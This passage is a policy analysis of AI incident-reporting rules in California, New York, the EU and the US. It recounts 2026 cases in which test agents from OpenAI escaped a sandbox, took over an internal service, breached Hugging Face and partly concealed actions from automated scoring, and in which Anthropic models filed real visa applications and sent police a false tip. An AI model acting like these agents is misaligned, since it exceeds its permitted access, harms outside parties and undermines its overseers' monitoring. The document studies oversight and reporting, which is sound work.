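California has slowly begun to add the missing checks. Moses lists two newer laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of government-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires people who audit AI to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend, by 16 November, whether to require independent verification, auditors inside companies and broader incident reporting. In December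 legislators introduced AB 1. Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026) thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been originally.

Before the first reports arrive, New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that its researchers will study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them. This could give the state some of its own expertise to judge what companies tell it. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would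 also require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

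## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer very capable AI models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Act gives the regulator more information and much greater powers than California's SB 53 does, but it guarantees the public less information.

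### Models with systemic risk

The act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can do a wide range of tasks, and their very advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

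The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue test, so a start-up that crosses it has the same basic duties as Google. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, so the Commission may hear about a model while the company is still training it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of that part of the act, lists four duties for these companies:

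- test the model by current standards, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Its preamble also exempts purely internal use, unless that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the act covers Anthropic's internal use of Model 2, whereas SB 53 explicitly covers risks from internal use.

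### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 does not define an adequate assessment or specify how quickly companies must report. A voluntary code published in July 2025 supplies these details. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic's August risk report had no heading for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

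The company first writes a framework, similar to the safety frameworks that many developers already publish. The framework divides risks into tiers, states which safeguards each tier requires and explains who is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it. At least once a year, the company must review the framework and any failures to follow it. It must explain each change to the AI Office.

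The second document is the model report, which is due by the time the company releases the model. The AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report also includes random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only flattering results, a weakness of most system cards.

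The public is entitled to much less. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. California's SB 53 has no such condition, so it may be the main reason Europeans can read some of these frameworks.

The code also requires outside testing, which SB 53 does not. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions:

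- **The model is no more dangerous than an earlier one.** The company must know the earlier model well and have good grounds for considering its risks acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, and it must have no known differences that could increase the risk.
- **The company cannot find a suitable evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

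The first exception should rarely apply to a company's new flagship model, since companies build these to outperform their predecessors. The second is easier to abuse because few organisations can do this work, and a company could offer terms that none of them would accept. In its model report, however, the company must justify not using an outside evaluator.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

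Signatories must look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, and give users and other companies a way to report them. A company's deadline for its first report depends on the kind of harm and starts on the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Kind of harm | First report due within | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An AI agent wrecks the control system of a power grid |
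| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Thieves copy the weights of an unreleased version |
| Death | 10 days | A man dies after following a model's advice on medication |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | An agent's faulty instructions cause a chemical spill |

A company has longer to report a death than a break-in. It can take time to establish whether a model contributed to a death, and a break-in may still be spreading. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

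Suppose a customer uses an AI agent to test the security of its own network. On 22 February 2027 the agent goes outside that network and breaks into a furniture retailer's payment system. The retailer traces the attack and shows the evidence to the model's developer on 3 March.

1. **By 8 March**, five days after learning of the model's role, the developer sends its first report. It gives the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events and what the developer has done so far.
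2. **By 5 April**, four weeks later, it sends an update, because agents working for other customers may still have the same fault.
3. **On 15 April** it finishes repairing the fault, which resolves the incident.
4. **By 14 June**, 60 days later, it sends the final report with an analysis of the root cause. In this case, a safeguard that should have kept the agent inside the permitted network did not cover a newly added tool.

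The developer must keep its records of the incident for at least five years. Under SB 53 it would probably not have to report this incident, since nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. Even the European code does not require a separate report on a near miss, though companies must consider near misses when they assess their risks.

### Who signed and who refused

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Mistral and IBM also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

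Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The complaint that it went beyond the act has some basis, because Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor a five-day deadline. But the act also requires the Commission to help bring about a code that spells out the duties in Article 55, so the code has to be more detailed than the article.

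A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain the differences, and warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. If Meta took three weeks to report stolen weights, it would have to persuade the AI Office that this was not an undue delay, even though it never promised to report within five days.

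Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance with the act, but Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Incidents involving high-risk systems

Article 73 of the act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, not by the computing power behind them. Examples include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or controls part of a water supply, so many of the hiring tools covered by New York City's Local Law 144 would count.

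According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider normally reports to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. It must report within 15 days, or within ten after a death and two after serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. When the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the report usually goes to the AI Office instead.

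The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. For example, similar reports from several countries might reveal that a hiring tool is biased, which a single applicant's rejection would be unlikely to show.

This incident-reporting duty was due to start in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

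Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act with the amendments marked, shows that the postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems and does not mention Article 73. In practice, it still delays reporting under Article 73, because a company cannot have a duty to report on high-risk systems before the law classifies any system as high-risk.

Even then, many older systems may be exempt, because the act will apply to a system already on the market at its start date only if the provider later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 and keeps using it unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 73 for years. National authorities are also behind schedule. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a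 few countries had named their official contact points, although the deadline was August 2025, and that the final guidance on Article 73 had not appeared.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties under Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. For newer models, the AI Office can now do the following on the Commission's behalf:

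- demand documents and answers by a deadline;
- evaluate a model, with access to its source code if needed, and appoint outside experts to help;
- require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it;
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission's power to evaluate models may matter more than the fines. A company that refuses the Commission access risks a fine, whereas METR can examine Anthropic's models and records only on terms that Anthropic accepts. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, either because the company's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk.

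The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and some concerned copyright. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees, so it covers far more people than SB 53 does.

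The Commission sharpened its language after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said the AI Office had asked questions about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient.

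Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that they happened during testing, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. If the companies successfully argue that the exclusion applies, the AI Office will have little authority over models before release, when dangerous abilities first appear.

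Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request. That may be enough to read the answers, but it is very few to test several frontier models in depth.

### The price of confidentiality

The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information it receives. Supporters can argue that this gets the office better information, because a developer can hand over an unredacted framework without competitors reading it, and can describe a faulty safeguard without showing attackers how to exploit it. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on reporting data breaches, under which a report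 does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The AI Office both receives the reports and investigates violations, so a cautious lawyer may still advise a company to write as little as possible.

Critics reply that a confidential report helps only if the regulator acts on it. In the invented case of the furniture retailer, another developer with the same gap in its safeguards could close it within days of a warning. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely. OpenAI notified the EU about its agents' breach of Hugging Face. However, Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had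 learned of the breach from a company's blog post.

The critics have the stronger case on sharing lessons from incidents, because the law already allows the AI Office to do so. The act's confidentiality rules allow the Commission to issue warnings and to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. For example, the AI Office could tell every frontier developer that agents had escaped through newly added tools, without naming the company or the victim. However, Article 55 does not oblige it to send such a warning, or to publish even the anonymised yearly information that California's law requires.

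## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach was the first prominent test of the incident reporting rules in California's SB 53, which had been in force for about six months. Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from documents that the two companies and METR chose to publish.

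### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had three warnings before the agents got into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from the 38-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | A team inside OpenAI |
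| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July | OpenAI's security staff. On 6 July they told the software's maker about the flaw |
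| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and cut them off | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the breach had affected its data | Neither company yet knew whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
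| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs | The public |

The first warning came about six weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents had built a way to exchange messages, or did not see why it was important. They had the software fixed, and the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The same sentence in the technical report, published the same day, uses "could have" instead of "should have".

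Under reporting laws, the deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI's staff saw parts of this one three times without recognising how serious it was, so it is hard to say when the deadline would have started.

Hugging Face was much quicker to disclose the attack. Within days of stopping the intrusion, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that it did not know which model they used. It had already told law enforcement. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials from its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

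OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement the next day. It named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, described the other as a more capable, unreleased model, and outlined the attack. It also said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This refers to the alert of 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The statement did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July.

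More details came slowly. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services. At about the same time, Hugging Face published its own account, which is 23 pages long according to Fortune.

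In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. The gap was nearly eight weeks if counted from the observation in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed at the time of the article. Still, OpenAI published a detailed account, including its own mistakes, 37 days after making the discovery. That was within the deadline that the EU's code of practice sets for a final report, which only the regulator would see.

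### Testing the breach against SB 53

OpenAI did not have to report the breach to California, according to the state. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", the local news site Mission Local reported.

The breach clearly does not fit three of SB 53's four types of reportable incident. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt, and this breach injured nobody. OpenAI did lose control of its agents for several days, so the breach would have counted as a loss of control if someone had been hurt.

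The breach was not a catastrophe under the law either. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They acted without meaningful human oversight, which fits the law's description of a dangerous cyberattack, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

Deception is the difficult case because the law does not require it to cause injury, only to materially increase catastrophic risk, and exempts tests designed to provoke it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

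But the exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could break into software it had given them as a target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. METR and Redwood later found that some agents had taken steps to conceal their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the concealment was aimed at the test's automated scoring, not at OpenAI's staff. They would find it harder to argue that the episode showed no increase in risk, since OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot" for the world.

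The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than Snow's answer suggests, although a court could decide either way. Snow also gave that answer 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of concealment. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is reasonable, but this incident differs from ordinary ones, in which an AI company is the victim or a customer misuses its product. Here, OpenAI's own models attacked a company outside the test without being told to.

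A compulsory report would have added little. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file a confidential report, which needed only a few plain sentences. OpenAI told the public more than that on 21 July. The duty would have mattered more if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion or had kept quiet about it, because OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to disclose anything.

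No public official can say how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, a question raised by KQED. In September, Mission Local reported that Reuters had connected OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

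Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach shows a need for better rules on sharing information. Senator Scott Wiener thinks that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to compulsory audits and a duty to prevent such incidents.

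### Europe, and OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable under the EU's AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. One likely gap is that the act excludes models still in development. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, though the version in the test ran with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If only the prototype had taken part, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it did not have to report the breach to the AI Office.

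If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice, OpenAI's first report was due within five days, by 25 July.

On 22 August OpenAI asked California's legislators to make SB 53 stricter. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. According to the blogger Goryachev, the company wanted two additions: monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both respond directly to what went wrong in July. With monitoring of this kind, somebody might have understood the warnings in May and June. But neither addition would lower the threshold for reporting, so a company could meet both and still keep a similar breach to itself. (The White House dealt with disclosure in October, when its new task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, as Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident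 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes.)

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation was also voluntary. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR investigate with Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe and under control. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

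The agreement set seven questions, covering which models took part and what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not be sure what the search had missed. After they pointed this out in a draft, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. The two sets overlapped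 and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

To check whether this larger collection was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the agents involved. The extra visits also corrected mistakes. For instance, until the third visit, the investigators thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, when it was an agent's name.

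They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves either, so they had to rely on staff to supply the data they asked for.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each. AI agents did much of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators warn that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. The investigation used up the free credits, so they did not enrich METR, but they let OpenAI determine how fast the work could go. OpenAI had raised the usage limit tenfold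 by the third visit.

It helped to have outsiders look at the raw material, because they reached a different conclusion about why the agents had gone to Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its statement of 21 July that the models were after the solutions to their test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The difference may affect how a developer tries to prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

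### A good precedent, or OpenAI's terms?

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. METR wanted companies to log cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have the worst ones investigated in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. It had already documented 44 such cases at four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The Decoder's summary of the proposal allows a comparison between what METR wanted and what it got.

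| What METR asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | No use of the main model, but free use of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
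| An answer on whether the planned fixes would remove the causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also written that a narrower first investigation could give the public some basic facts sooner, and OpenAI agreed to roughly that. The investigators did not examine the larger questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security failure went, or how well the company investigated and repaired it.

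OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the observation in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert of 27 June and the outage of early July fall within the period, but the investigators could not assess how OpenAI responded to them. Nearly all of the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

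OpenAI also had the right to redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the work, and used it partly to protect trade secrets. The private version of the report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the top of the report, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

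METR thinks the investigation "sets an excellent precedent". Although no law required it to, OpenAI let outsiders in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions openly and invited them back twice to fill gaps.

Critics reply that OpenAI set restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. Some would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and writes its own conclusions. Calvin thought the investigators had done a good job but noted that their report hardly discusses OpenAI's failures as an organisation, including what the company knew and when.

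The critics' best evidence is a footnote in which the investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them on that. But any evaluator that depends on invitations will feel the same pressure, even if the contract includes no right to redact.

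The findings on the agents' behaviour are fairly reliable, because the investigators saw the raw records and tested whether they were complete. OpenAI's account of its own conduct has had much less outside scrutiny. For example, the company reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the fix is simple and already in place. The METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for the company, supporting its lawyers.

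### Seven changes to the rules

In September 2026, GovAI published seven proposals for reporting regimes in the EU and the American states. The breach shows what each might change.

1. **Report near misses.** The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July was a near miss, since agents had taken over an internal service without, as far as staff then knew, harming anyone outside. If such events had been reportable, California's 15 days would have ended on 20 July, a week after the breach. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, three days before it began. Even then a regulator would have had to act extraordinarily fast. Near-miss reports are more likely to help by revealing a pattern or warning other developers.

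2. **Include training, testing and internal use.** The first warning in May came from models in training, and the breach came from a test. This proposal would remove the argument that Europe's rules do not reach unreleased models, and would narrow California's exception for deception during tests. Without it, a developer might have to report an agent that escapes from a customer's computer but not one that escapes from the developer's own laboratory.

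3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents.** Neither California nor the EU required OpenAI to admit METR and Redwood, and OpenAI could decide what they were allowed to ask. A compulsory investigation could cover the decision of 27 June to let the test continue. It would need investigators whom the developer does not choose, and there are few people with the necessary skills.

4. **Make agents easier to trace.** Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and OpenAI's link to the attack took until 20 July to emerge. With reliable attribution, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it detected the intrusion. The difficulty is that an agent capable of breaking out may also be capable of removing a label, so the identification would have to depend on something outside its control.

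5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and the investigators had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the first message board, though the company says it preserved the underlying storage. It copied the second board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control to alter it. The investigators think that they probably did not, but could not rule it out. A good rule might also require the developer to keep the model itself available for investigators to run.

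6. **Pilot a safe harbor for early, candid reports.** OpenAI published its mistakes and now faces an investigation by the Attorney General, which other companies will have noticed. A promise of leniency could make them more willing to report. It could also protect a company that ignored clear warnings, so a pilot should probably cover the act of reporting and leave the company liable for the conduct that led to the incident.

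7. **Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons.** OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the breach, provided that OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. At present OpenAI can drop the rule whenever it likes. Under GovAI's proposal, it would have to submit such a plan, and someone would later check whether staff really do pause the tests.

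## Sharing incidents between companies and with the US government

OpenAI's public statement about the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. Companies also have private channels for such warnings. Since October, the US government has also been asking for reports, largely because of a later disclosure by Anthropic.

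### What Anthropic disclosed, and to whom

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in, from January, which it had missed in its July search. All four happened during hacking exercises from the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had left the exercises connected to the internet. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published. Anthropic has notified everyone affected, though in the January case it did so at least six months after the break-in.

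Anthropic also corrected its July account. It had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models treated the targets as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. After a slower analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic says it made the earlier mistake partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. Reporting rules can allow for this with a short first report followed by updates, as the EU's code of practice does.

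The next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dealt with less harmful behaviour, but some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide.

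| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When Anthropic found it | Whom Anthropic told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | The affected parties and, on 9 September, the public |
| 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | The State Department on 8 October, and the White House and the public by 9 October |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | Late September | The police in early October, and the public on 9 October |

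Neither government body seems to have realised that an AI model was responsible until Anthropic made contact. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A State Department official said that the department's systems were never compromised and that nobody had processed the applications, but did not indicate that anyone had noticed them. Both incidents would probably have stayed secret if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

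The police called the delay of about two months "unacceptable". About ten weeks passed between 18 July and late September, when Anthropic learned of the tip, and then perhaps one or two more before the police heard. A legal deadline that starts on discovery can shorten only the second period. Shortening the first requires better monitoring. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring works.

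Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But the State Department and the Philadelphia police publicly confirmed their involvement almost at once.

Governments can also warn developers. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the model's internet access was intentional in that test.

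### What Washington demands and what it can enforce

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, days before Anthropic's October disclosure. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) On 9 October the task force's leaders responded in a statement to Axios that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. It also did not define an incident or set a deadline in days.

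The statement referred to a memorandum that the leading developers had signed with the White House. The memorandum is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The demand is therefore best understood as strong political pressure. Companies that want government contracts or fear new laws may still comply, but a company that refused would not clearly be breaking the law.

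*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as the task force's first "action". The task force later held its first formal meeting, on 15 October, and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to design a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Some practical details are still missing. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force has a 120-day deadline. If the 120 days began at the 15 October meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027.

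The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

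*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, also supplies the definitions that the task force's statement lacked. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions would cover much more than California's SB 53 does, including the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach.

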